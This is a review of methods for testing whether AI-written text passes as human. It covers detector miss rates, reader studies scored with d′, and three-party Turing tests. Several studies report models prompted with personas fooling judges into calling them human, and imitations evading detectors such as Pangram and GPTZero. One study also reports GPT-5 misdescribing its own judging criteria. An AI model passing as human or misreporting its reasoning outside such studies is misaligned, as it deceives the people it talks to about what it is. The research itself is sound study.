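Even well-matched texts can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the writing. Epoch AI removed titles and headings because a detector might rely on those instead of the prose. GPT-5.5 also wrote about one and a half times the requested length, so Epoch AI cut its passages short at the end of a sentence. Only GPT-5.5's passages then stopped in the middle of a thought, which could have identified them, so Epoch AI removed the last sentences of the other passages too.

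Published datasets contain cruder giveaways. Bevendorff and colleagues found one where prompts made up half of the text attributed to a particular model, and another where some machine texts were a single character long. Human texts usually vary widely in length, with a few very long ones, while most models produce texts within a narrow range of lengths. A judge could score well on such data by looking at length alone.

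Chatbots often use markdown, a notation in which asterisks and hash signs mark bold text and headings. A test of the prose alone should remove markdown from both the human and machine texts, but a test of whether an assistant's answers look human to its users should keep it, because users see the formatting too.

Models also add remarks such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation", and sometimes refuse the task. Milička and colleagues removed both from their cleaned texts and kept the originals. Removing refusals leaves only what the model was willing to write, so the results should include the number removed. An easy final check is to train a simple program on only the length, line breaks and last few characters of each text. The texts need more work if the program can tell the human ones from the machine ones.

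### What the detectors missed

For each of the 99 authors, Epoch AI showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five of the author's passages and asked each model for a new piece in the same style, on a subject of its choice. It then gave the same model a plain request to write on that subject. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted passages.

| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
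|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI from a plain request, missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| – fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| – blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| – scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

A detector's score therefore describes a model under a particular prompt. The second row does not show that these models cannot write text that passes, or the third that they normally do. The study also does not show which model writes most like a person, because the ranking depends on the detector. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations and 5% of GPT-5.5's, while Originality.ai missed 14% of Gemini's and 27% of GPT-5.5's.

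Scientific writing may be the hardest to identify as human or machine-written because its conventions leave authors less room to differ. Epoch AI did not test this explanation, but it would fit the results of Wang and colleagues, in which models imitated people better in news and email than in blogs and forums.

The study's subgroups are small. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations, but that is only 16 of 33 passages, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 65%. All the passages are about 500 words long, and the results apply to the detector versions of June 2026. The published method doesn't mention a check for copied sentences. Given what Gupta and Ishihara found with an earlier Gemini model, some of the missed passages might contain sentences copied from the human authors being imitated.

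How a study counts "Mixed" verdicts, which both Pangram and GPTZero can return, also affects the miss rate. Epoch AI counted them as misses because a machine wrote every AI passage in full. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

### Texts with more than one author

Many real texts are mixed, and someone has to decide which of them count as machine-written. Dycke and colleagues express one common rule as a threshold, τ. A text counts as AI-written if

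(words produced by AI) / (all words) ≥ τ

Whether a partly AI-written text counts as AI-written depends on τ, the threshold for the AI's share of the text. If an AI wrote 140 words of a 400-word essay, its share is 35%, so the essay is AI-written at a τ of 10% and human-written at a τ of 50%. Dycke and colleagues calculate the share in tokens rather than words. In the texts they logged, the average AI share was 51%, and human and AI passages alternated more than twenty times per text. Older datasets seldom state a threshold. Two of them label every text as AI, including some in which Dycke and colleagues found no AI words.

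The threshold also determines which detector verdicts count as mistakes. With τ at 50%, Pangram had a false-positive rate of 15.5% on the logged texts, compared with 0% in Epoch AI's study. The higher rate does not mean that Pangram got worse, because under this rule a text that is 40% AI counts as human, and flagging it is an error. Dycke and colleagues also treated "Mixed" verdicts as AI.

Many policies limit the kind of AI help more than the amount. A university might allow an AI to polish a sentence but not to supply the argument. Dycke and colleagues tested detectors under such a rule, counting a sentence as AI-written only if the AI did more than polish the language. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the sentences that count as AI-written and is usually right when it flags one. Pangram's F1 was 0.85 when every mostly AI-written sentence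 counted and 0.25 when polished sentences were excluded. A detector receives the sentence without the request that led to it, so enforcing such a policy requires a record of the requests.

Another kind of definition counts text as human if it resembles a collection of human writing, regardless of who produced it. A stock phrase can then count as human even if a machine generated it. This is close to human-likeness as defined at the start.

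Edited machine text can reasonably go in either the human or the machine group. *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,187 prompts, each with a human answer, a machine answer, a version of the machine answer revised by an expert editor, and six versions revised by other models. Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is, separated human answers from unedited machine answers with an AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC was 0.61 for human against expert-edited answers, and 0.77 when the expert-edited answers were treated as human and compared with the unedited ones. By this measure, the edited answers were closer to the human answers than to the machine drafts they came from.

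The models used in *Beemo* are old and mostly small. Its human answers average 153 tokens, its machine answers 216 and its expert-edited ones 184, and these differences in length may account for part of the scores. The editors were supposed to change 20% to 40% of each answer but changed about 70% on average, so a label such as "lightly edited" is only reliable if someone has measured the changes.

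### What to record

| Part of the comparison | Details to record |
|---|---|
| Human texts | Source, date and proof of authorship; register; the writers' skill and first language; number of authors and texts per author |
| Machine texts | Exact model version and date; base or post-trained; full prompt, including hidden instructions; sampling settings; samples per prompt |
| Matching | Method; the topics, openings or samples supplied; amount of text copied from them |
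| Cleaning | Everything removed or shortened; lengths before and after; number of refusals; where the untouched originals are |
| Mixed authorship | Threshold for the AI share; kinds of help allowed; measured amount of editing |
| Judge | Type of reader or exact detector version; treatment of "Mixed" and undecided verdicts |

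## Asking readers whether a person or a machine wrote a text

The most direct way to find out whether readers think a person wrote a text is to hide its source and ask them. Unlike a judge in a live chat, the reader sees only the finished text. Researchers mainly use two tasks. In a single-text task, the reader sees one text and answers "human" or "machine". In a two-choice task, the reader sees a human text and a machine text together and picks the human one, or sometimes the machine one. Published accuracy ranges from chance to nearly perfect, partly because the same reader scores differently on the two tasks.

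### One text or two

Readers can judge one text at a time or pick the human-written text from a pair. If half of the texts are machine-written, guessing gives 50% accuracy in either task. A single-text score depends on how suspicious the reader is, because a very suspicious reader catches more machine texts but also mislabels more human ones. In a two-choice task, the reader knows that exactly one text is human-written, so general suspicion doesn't affect the score. A reader may still favour whichever text comes first, so researchers randomize the order.

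Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates a reader's ability from this kind of bias. It assumes that every text gives the reader an impression of how machine-like it is, and that these impressions vary equally for human and machine texts but are higher on average for machine texts. The gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). At a d′ of 0 the reader cannot tell the texts apart, and at 3 an unbiased reader is right more than nine times out of ten.

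In a single-text task,

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(25%) is −0.67. The second quantity, c, is the response bias, which is positive for readers who lean towards "human" and negative for those who lean towards "machine".

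Suppose that Ana calls 60% of machine texts and 20% of human texts machine-written, and Ben calls 84% and 46% machine-written. Ana is right 70% of the time and Ben 69%, and both have a d′ of about 1.1, so they are equally good at telling the texts apart. But c is 0.29 for Ana and −0.45 for Ben. Ben is more inclined to call a text machine-written, so he mislabels human texts more than twice as often as Ana does.

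In a two-choice task, the reader compares two impressions. Both of them vary, so the difference between them varies √2 times as much as either one. For a reader who does not favour one position,

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

A reader who is right 75% of the time when choosing between two texts has a d′ of 1.414 × 0.674, or about 0.95. Judging single texts without bias, the same reader would be right only 68% of the time. Two-choice scores should therefore be higher even if the readers are no better, so it is safer to compare d′ than percentages.

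A two-choice task also makes judges pick one text as human-written even if neither is. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 251 judges made 1,999 choices between opinion pieces, each time picking the one "written by a human". All the writers could use a chatbot, and most had pasted in its text almost unchanged. Tabach had told roughly half of the writers that software would scan their work for AI, and the judges picked those writers' pieces 54% of the time. In a single-text task, the judges could have called both pieces machine-written.

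### How many judgments a study needs

Suppose that readers are really right a proportion p of the time, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent judgments needed is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

Separating 55% from 50% takes about 780 judgments. The number falls to about 195 for 60% and about 30 for 75%.

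Judgments are rarely independent, though, because a good reader tends to be right repeatedly and an easy text is easy for everyone. If each reader makes a judgments and each text or pair receives b, then N judgments are worth about

N / [1 + (a − 1) × ρ_reader + (b − 1) × ρ_text]

independent ones. Here ρ_reader is the correlation between two judgments by the same reader, and ρ_text is the correlation between two judgments of the same text or pair. Tabach treated all 1,999 choices as independent and found a highly significant result (p = 0.0002). But only 21 people wrote the pieces, so one or two convincing writers could account for the whole lead.

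*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a systematic review of human detection, has the opposite problem. It collected 30 recent studies of text, images and voices and used the number of raters as the sample size, however many items each one judged. In one of these studies, two raters identified AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, even a perfect score gives a confidence interval that reaches down to 34%, so this study does not count as clearly better than chance. That is reasonable for a conclusion about raters in general, because two people are weak evidence about anyone else, but these two were obviously not guessing. By this method, only 2 of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above 50%. Ramos also screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results.

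Readers may be able to tell the texts apart even if their score is not significantly above chance. If they get 52 of 100 judgments right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 62%, so they may be guessing or their true accuracy may be 60%. To show that the texts are practically indistinguishable to these readers, a researcher has to decide in advance which scores are close enough to chance, such as those between 45% and 55%. The confidence interval, usually a 90% one for this purpose, must then fit inside that range. If readers are guessing, about 860 independent judgments give an 80% chance that it will.

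In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) concluded that people cannot tell machine-written news from human-written news, because readers' ratings of the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.38). Readers made 2,318 judgments, but about 98% of the items were machine-written. If readers saw them in that proportion, only about 46 judgments concerned human texts. With so few, the study had a roughly even chance of missing a real gap of 0.3 standard deviations, which corresponds to 58% correct in a two-choice task.

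### Readers at chance

Some of the early results are more convincing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) paid 780 online workers to judge five passages each, a little over 100 words long, from stories, news articles and recipes. Workers who saw human texts mixed with texts by GPT-2, a model from 2019, were right 57.9% of the time. Those who saw human texts mixed with texts by GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, were right 49.9% of the time. The GPT-3 result is based on about 1,950 judgments, enough to put the true accuracy within roughly two points of 50% if the judgments were close to independent.

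The workers also answered "human" about two thirds of the time. The reported figures imply that they called about 36% of GPT-3's texts and about 35% of the human ones machine-written, so d′ was close to 0 and c was about 0.4. They underestimated what the model could do. One thought a machine could not have written about a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written that text. Training with three practice passages, including answers and explanations, raised accuracy to 55%, and two other short forms of training helped less.

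Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman reported much the same in 2023 for job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles. Across six experiments, their 4,600 participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). The participants relied on plausible but misleading cues, such as taking personal pronouns as a sign of a human author (*LLM or Human?*, 2026).

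### Readers who do much better

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four freelancers did not use language models for writing. On the first 60 articles, they flagged 57% of those by GPT-4o and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, a d′ of about 0.1. The other five often wrote or edited with language models. Without training or feedback, they flagged 93% of the GPT-4o articles and 3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3.

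These five then judged another 240 articles, including some by two other 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and some that the researchers had tried to disguise. Across all 300 articles, the majority verdict was wrong once. Individually, the five were right between 79% and 96% of the time, or about 91% on average. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99% of the time. A single expert is therefore likely to make far more mistakes than one in 300.

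Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also chose readers who knew language models well. Nineteen students and researchers in natural language processing judged texts in nine languages, each in their native language, and were right 87.6% of the time on average. That average combines mostly two-choice tasks with a few in which guessing would be right only 33% or 25% of the time, and most of the datasets had only one reader. Some of the accuracy came from layout, because the machine texts often had bullet points and markdown while the human texts were plain blocks. After the readers revised the prompts to address the differences they had noticed, average accuracy on 13 datasets fell to 72.5%.

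A broader group of readers did worse in *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), where 214 people judged 500 texts, half of them human-written, in ten genres. About 59% of the 7,943 judgments that passed quality checks were correct, and readers leaned slightly towards answering "human". Two automated tools reached 88% on the same texts. The readers' score is close to Ramos's average of 58% for application statements and academic writing.

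### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

Zhao and colleagues tested whether readers can still tell AI answers from human ones as models change. They showed 3,824 people a short story about a subject such as deception, irony or a misunderstanding, followed by two answers to a question about it. A person had written one answer, and GPT-4 or GPT-5 had written the other. The researchers used only correct answers, so that readers could not rely on mistakes. Half of the readers had to pick the AI's answer, and the other half had to pick the person's. Sixteen readers judged each pair, and nobody judged more than one. The task was the same for both models.

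| Judge | Task | d′ with GPT-4's answers | d′ with GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Find the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People | Find the person's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same model | Find the AI's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same model | Find the person's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ from the answers for each position without adjusting for the comparison of two texts, so their values must be divided by √2 to be comparable with the 0.95 above. This makes the readers' values 0.96 and 0.78 for GPT-4, and 0.54 and 0.19 for GPT-5. An unbiased reader with these values would be right about 75%, 71%, 65% and 55% of the time.

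When readers see one answer by a person and one by an AI, asking which is the AI's is logically the same as asking which is the person's. Readers nevertheless did better when asked to find the AI's, so the wording of the question can change the result.

GPT-4's negative score means it was wrong more often than chance would predict. It tended to pick the longer answer as the person's, and the longer answer was usually its own. GPT-5's scores of about 2 may be too low, because the researchers calculated d′ separately for each pair from only eight judgments. With so few judgments, the standard correction that keeps a perfect score from giving an infinite d′ caps it at 2.56.

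The simple classifier described earlier, which used 12 features of the answers, distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. The text therefore contained only slightly less evidence of its source, but readers did much worse at identifying it. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typing errors. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and still had few typing errors. Many readers still treated length as a sign of AI.

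The researchers also compared how much weight readers and the classifier gave to each feature. Their measure is 1 if the two sets of weights match and 0 if they are unrelated. For readers, the measure fell from 0.78 with GPT-4 to 0.62 with GPT-5 when they looked for the AI's answer, and from 0.70 to 0.35 when they looked for the person's. When GPT-5 was the judge, the measure was 0.92 in both tasks.

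The experiment covers only eight stories, and the GPT-5 test used new human answers and new readers, so the model was not the only thing that changed. Typing errors are also a useful clue in answers that volunteers type into a web form, but an editor would have removed them from a published article.

### Why the results differ

The evidence is strongest for feedback, because researchers assigned it at random. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech readers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, in which GPT-4o and a human author had each continued the same text. Readers who learned the right answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who got no feedback. The odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair for readers who got feedback, while the others did not improve. Practice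 alone seems to help little, and Kalashnikova and colleagues also found a learning effect too small to matter.

The table puts several of the results on one scale. The d′ values for the single-text scores from Clark and colleagues and from Kalashnikova and colleagues assume unbiased readers.

| Study and readers | Task | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, online workers, GPT-3 | Single texts | 50% | 0.0 |
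| Russell and colleagues, four who did not write with language models | Single texts | 52% | 0.1 |
| Milička and colleagues, no feedback | Pairs | 55% | 0.2 |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues, 214 people | Single texts | 59% | 0.5 |
| Milička and colleagues, feedback | Pairs | 65% | 0.5 |
| Russell and colleagues, five who often wrote with language models | Single texts | 95% | 3.3 |

The largest gap in accuracy by far is between readers with more and less experience of using language models. Differences between texts don't explain it, because the nine freelancers all judged the same 60 articles. But nine people is a small sample, and their experience was not randomly assigned. People who work with words may both use language models more and read more closely. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at identifying GPT-5's answers,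 but no better at identifying the person's. Among the Czech readers, frequent use of AI made no clear difference. In the Villanova study of short stories, readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI guessed better. The experience that helps may be reading and correcting a lot of machine-written prose, which many chatbot users never do.

Length probably matters too, because a longer text contains more evidence. If every 100 words contained the same amount of independent evidence, d′ would grow with the square root of the length, so a reader with a d′ of 0.2 on 100 words would reach 0.6 on 900. The short passages may explain some of the low scores, but not all of them, because Russell's less experienced readers had whole articles and still did little better than guessing.

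Readers' accuracy can vary widely between registers. In two-choice tasks with Vietnamese texts, Wang and colleagues found 80% accuracy for news and 51% for Wikipedia articles. They suspect that models have largely memorized Wikipedia, which makes up much of the training text in languages with few other sources. Accuracy on single Arabic tweets was 50%, though their short length may also contribute. Kalashnikova and colleagues found factual and highly structured formats easier to identify than more complex genres.

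How well readers do depends on the model, but text from newer or larger models is not always harder to identify. Clark's workers did worse with GPT-3 than with GPT-2 in an otherwise identical test. But one Italian reader in the study by Wang and colleagues judged 88% of pairs correctly when the machine text came from a small model adapted to Italian, and nearly all of them when it came from two much larger models. A reader's method can also stop working when the model changes. One of Russell's five experts detected 93% to 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude in the second and third rounds, but only 17% of those by o1-pro. The experts' near-perfect record was with models from 2024 and may not hold for current ones.

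### The cues readers use

Clark's workers often gave contradictory reasons, citing formality, spelling mistakes and clarity as evidence of both human and machine authorship. They commented nearly twice as often on form as on content. Russell's experts mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations, followed by sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%) and quotations (22%). They could recognize machine-written articles by their invented quotations because every person quoted sounded like the rest of the article.

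The accuracy of a text can also mislead readers. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that readers identified 58.6% of false AI-written news items as machine-written, but only 44.6% of accurate ones. Readers may have taken a suspicious claim as a sign that a machine wrote the text. The table lists this and other cues that misled readers.

| Cue | What readers inferred | What the studies found |
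|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar | A person (inexperienced readers) | People made more errors than the models |
| Unusual words | A machine (inexperienced readers) | Models overused particular words, such as "testament" and "crucial", which people also use |
| Contractions and slang | A person (one expert) | o1-pro used them often |
| A longer answer | A machine | True of GPT-4, but not of GPT-5 |
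| Easy reading | A person | The AI text was usually the easier one |
| A static style, heavy with nouns | A machine | Czech readers without feedback were wrong more often when the AI's text was livelier |
| A false claim | A machine | Accurate machine-written news often passed as human |

The tendency to take the easier text for the human one was especially strong. Without feedback, Czech readers' odds of choosing correctly were almost eight times higher when they found the human text easier to read. With feedback, the odds were about three times higher.

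Vocabulary is a good cue, but it can mislead. When Russell's experts mistook human writing for a machine's, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, often because the author had used a word such as "delve". Only one of the five experts noticed that models favoured certain names, although Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles. Because the experts looked for different things, they tended to make different mistakes, which made the majority verdict more accurate.

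Readers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Russell's inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, not far below the experts' 4.4. Czech readers who received no feedback were least accurate when they were most confident, with accuracy below 50%, though confidence was justified among those who received feedback.

Judges can also misdescribe how they decide. GPT-5 reported that greater detail made an answer seem more like AI, but it tended to judge more detailed answers to be human-written. People's explanations matched their choices better. It is still best to check judges' reasons against their choices, as Zhao and colleagues did, before using those reasons as evidence of what reveals that a machine wrote a text.

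### Which text readers like

Wang and colleagues also asked ten of their readers to choose a favourite from a human text, a machine text and a machine text from the revised prompt, or to reject all three. The readers chose the human text about half of the time. This supports the researchers' conclusion that people do not always prefer human writing, but it is still more often than the third of the time expected from choosing among the three texts at random. Individual tastes varied widely. For 300 Chinese questions, one reader preferred the human answer 7 times and another 284 times.

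### A small reader study

One person can run a useful two-choice study with 40 readers and 40 pairs of texts.

1. Before collecting data, write down the question, the kind of reader it concerns and the main measure. Anyone who hopes to show that readers cannot tell the texts apart should also fix the range that will count as no difference.
2. Prepare 40 matched pairs with a different human author for each. Add two or three easy pairs, perhaps with texts from an old model, and analyse them separately. If readers fail on these too, they were probably not reading carefully.
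3. Give each reader 10 of the 40 pairs, in random order and with the human text randomly first or second, so that 10 readers judge each pair. Keep the session short. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30.
4. Ask exactly the same question every time, either "Which text did a person write?" or "Which text did a machine write?"
5. After each choice, ask how confident the reader is and why they chose that text. Do not reveal any answers until the end, unless the study is about learning, and leave ratings of quality to a separate group.
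6. Include a few simple questions about what the texts were about, and decide in advance whom to exclude. Milička and colleagues excluded 33 of 291 people for failing such questions.
7. Ask how often each reader writes or edits with a language model, and report frequent users separately.
8. Report the proportion correct, d′, a confidence interval that allows for repeated readers and texts, and the range of scores among readers. Then run a good detector on the same texts to see whether they contain evidence that the readers missed.

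If readers would normally see the text on its own, showing one text at a time is more realistic than showing pairs. The study should then use equal numbers of human and machine texts, tell readers that the split is equal, and never show anyone both texts from a pair. It should also report c.

The two-choice plan produces 400 judgments. If ρ_reader and ρ_text are both 0.05, these are equivalent to 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.05 + 9 × 0.05), or about 210 independent judgments. That is enough to detect readers who are right 60% of the time, but not 55%. Detecting 55% would require collecting about 1,500 judgments from roughly 150 readers and 150 pairs.

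## Testing whether a model passes as human in conversation

A judge in a live chat decides what the partner has to write about. A judge who thinks that a model is bad at arithmetic, or suspiciously good at it, can set a sum and follow up if the reply is evasive. This may produce evidence that a finished text would never contain, but the result then depends on how well the judge asks questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts of such chats to new people and to language models, who could not ask questions of their own. These judges identified GPT-4 as human more often than they did the real people.

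### One partner or two

Alan Turing described two versions of his test, which *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail. In the 1950 version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass as the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place, against a human opponent, and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often. In the 1952 version, a jury questions a single partner, either a person or a machine. Researchers now call these the three-party and two-party Turing tests, and a score of 50% means something different in each.

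The score in a two-party test, as in a single-text task, depends on how suspicious the judges are. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), 500 online participants each played one five-minute game. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, human 22% of the time. They called real people human only 67% of the time.

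Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, which does not differ significantly from 50%, so the researchers concluded that it had passed. But the judges were not just guessing, because they called real people human significantly more often, 67% of the time. The difference corresponds to a d′ of about 0.34. More trusting judges might have called 90% of people human. A machine that they called human half of the time would then have been fairly easy to tell apart, with a d′ of 1.28. The right baseline for a machine in a two-party test is therefore how often the judges call real people human.

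In a three-party test, the judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and picks the person. Judges who guess are right 50% of the time, however suspicious they are. By the formula for two-choice tasks, judges with a d′ of 0.34 would pick the person about 60% of the time and the machine about 40%, so GPT-4's 54% would become a win rate of about 40%.

Even in this version, an average accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that nobody can tell the model from a human, because half of the judges might always be right and the other half always wrong.

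Some contests have used a third pass mark, under which a machine only has to fool 30% of judges. It comes from Turing's prediction that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Turing's criterion was the comparison with the man and the woman, not this forecast.

### The five-minute games

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the largest recent three-party experiment, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays research participants. Each participant was to play eight games, four as the judge and four as the human partner. The judge saw the two chats side by side and had up to five minutes. Each chat typically had about eight short messages. The software delayed the machine's replies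 so that its speed wouldn't give it away.

The researchers told every language model in its prompt that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. Some models also received a persona prompt, with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers had picked this persona and the two main models after a pilot with five prompts and seven models, so the results are for the best combinations they had found. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human across 1,023 games.

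| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The top figure is reliable. It comes from 254 games, and by design each judge talked to GPT-4.5 with the persona only once, so a few gullible judges could not have produced it. The study included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention, and they mostly were. Some judges who chose ELIZA as the human explained that an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic.

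The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific workers with every machine. They could ask a fellow student about lunch spots on campus, although the researchers had given the models the current class schedule. They also asked more questions about logic and maths, but this doesn't explain much of the difference, because they did better than the Prolific workers with nearly every kind of question.

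Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, which is a strange sort of pass because reversing their verdicts would have identified the machine 73% of the time. If the aim is to be indistinguishable from a person, LLaMa's 56% is the better score because it is closer to chance. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine can beat most of them without being unlike all of them. They add that the human partners might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. This is a fair defence of saying that GPT-4.5 passed, but it doesn't show that the model was indistinguishable from a person.

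### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about jobs or their partner's day. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Far less often, they asked outright whether their partner was human (19%), tested awareness of things like the weather or the game's screen (13%), or tested knowledge and reasoning (12%).

The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the partner to ignore its instructions. Few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better at telling models from people anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. In the 2024 two-party test, however, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, which was better than average. The two tests differ in too many ways to prove that such questions have stopped working, but models are trained on a great deal of text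 about experiences such as being in love, which could help them answer convincingly.

When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned language style (27% of reasons) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many could only say they had a feeling. Judges tended to be right when they relied on how directly their partner handled questions, or on the partner not knowing something any AI should know.

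The transcripts contain more evidence than the judges used. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had software pick the human chat in each of 557 pairs from these games.

| Judge | All pairs | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPTZero | 89% | little different | little different |

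The persona misled the people and made both language models less accurate, but it had little effect on GPTZero. The text clearly still contained evidence of its origin that the people and the language models failed to use. GPTZero did badly only on ELIZA, at 59%, probably because ELIZA's canned sentences don't resemble language model output. The winning judges are all newer than the models they identified and may have been trained on text from those models, so they could do worse against current ones.

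### Fifteen minutes and no limit

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment in which every game lasted exactly 15 minutes. The 205 participants, again from Prolific, played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per chat. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games (89 of 150) and LLaMa won 56% (84 of 151), while ELIZA won 17%. Of the GPT-5 and LLaMa results, only GPT-5's is significantly above 50%, and only just.

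The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% win rate on Prolific to GPT-5's 59% can't be attributed to the change in time limit alone, because the model changed too. LLaMa and ELIZA played under both limits, and their win rates among Prolific workers fell by 9 and 11 points, though either drop could be due to chance. In the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

Temtsin and colleagues object to any time limit, because Turing's instructions for the game don't include one and a machine can use up a fixed time with long replies. They ran 37 three-party games without a limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and only one judge mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the person. The games took more than five minutes on average, and the researchers suggest that shorter limits may explain why other models passed.

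The choice of model and prompt seems a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed, and judges also identify related models in timed tests. They picked the person over GPT-4o in 79% of the five-minute games, and judges in another three-party test, with a seven-minute limit, identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten games. Testing a model that passes at 15 minutes without a time limit would settle the matter, but nobody has done this yet.

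### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In their three-party test, each judge sent a question to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, read both answers, and guessed which was which before asking the next question. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. The software gave the model the length of the person's answer so that judges could not identify the model by the length of its answers.

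Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right (47%), 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed because accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which was the criterion the researchers had set in advance.

That rule is easy to meet with so few games. By the formula given for reader studies, 36 verdicts give an 80% chance of detecting that judges beat chance only if their true accuracy is about 73%. Excluding undecided verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 35% to 67%, so the judges may usually be fooled or may be right two times out of three. The test also didn't include ELIZA as a check that the judges would have caught an obvious machine.

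In 23 of the 178 rounds, judges cited colloquial Finnish as evidence that an answer was human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. This model could write casual Finnish, which the judges evidently believed a model could not do.

Judges who know the person might be harder to fool. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system that imitates one of the researchers using ten years of private messages, and tested it on that researcher's friends and colleagues. These judges chose the system over a friend doing the same impression in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20. The first result is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. Wellyanto and colleagues say that neither rate differs significantly from chance, and offer the game they used for the test as their contribution.

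### What passing shows

Passing the test shows that a model can imitate a person under a particular prompt, time limit and set of judges, but not how an assistant normally writes. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a persona and 36% when it didn't, and both prompts told it to convince the judge that it was human. Without that instruction, an assistant would probably fail by admitting that it is an AI.

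Critics may call the persona a trick. Temtsin and colleagues compare similar prompts in earlier two-party tests to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would forgive its mistakes. The objection is weaker in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person competing for the same verdict. But the machine wins by matching the judge's idea of a human, and that idea changes as people learn what models can do, so next year's judges might reach different verdicts on the same transcripts.

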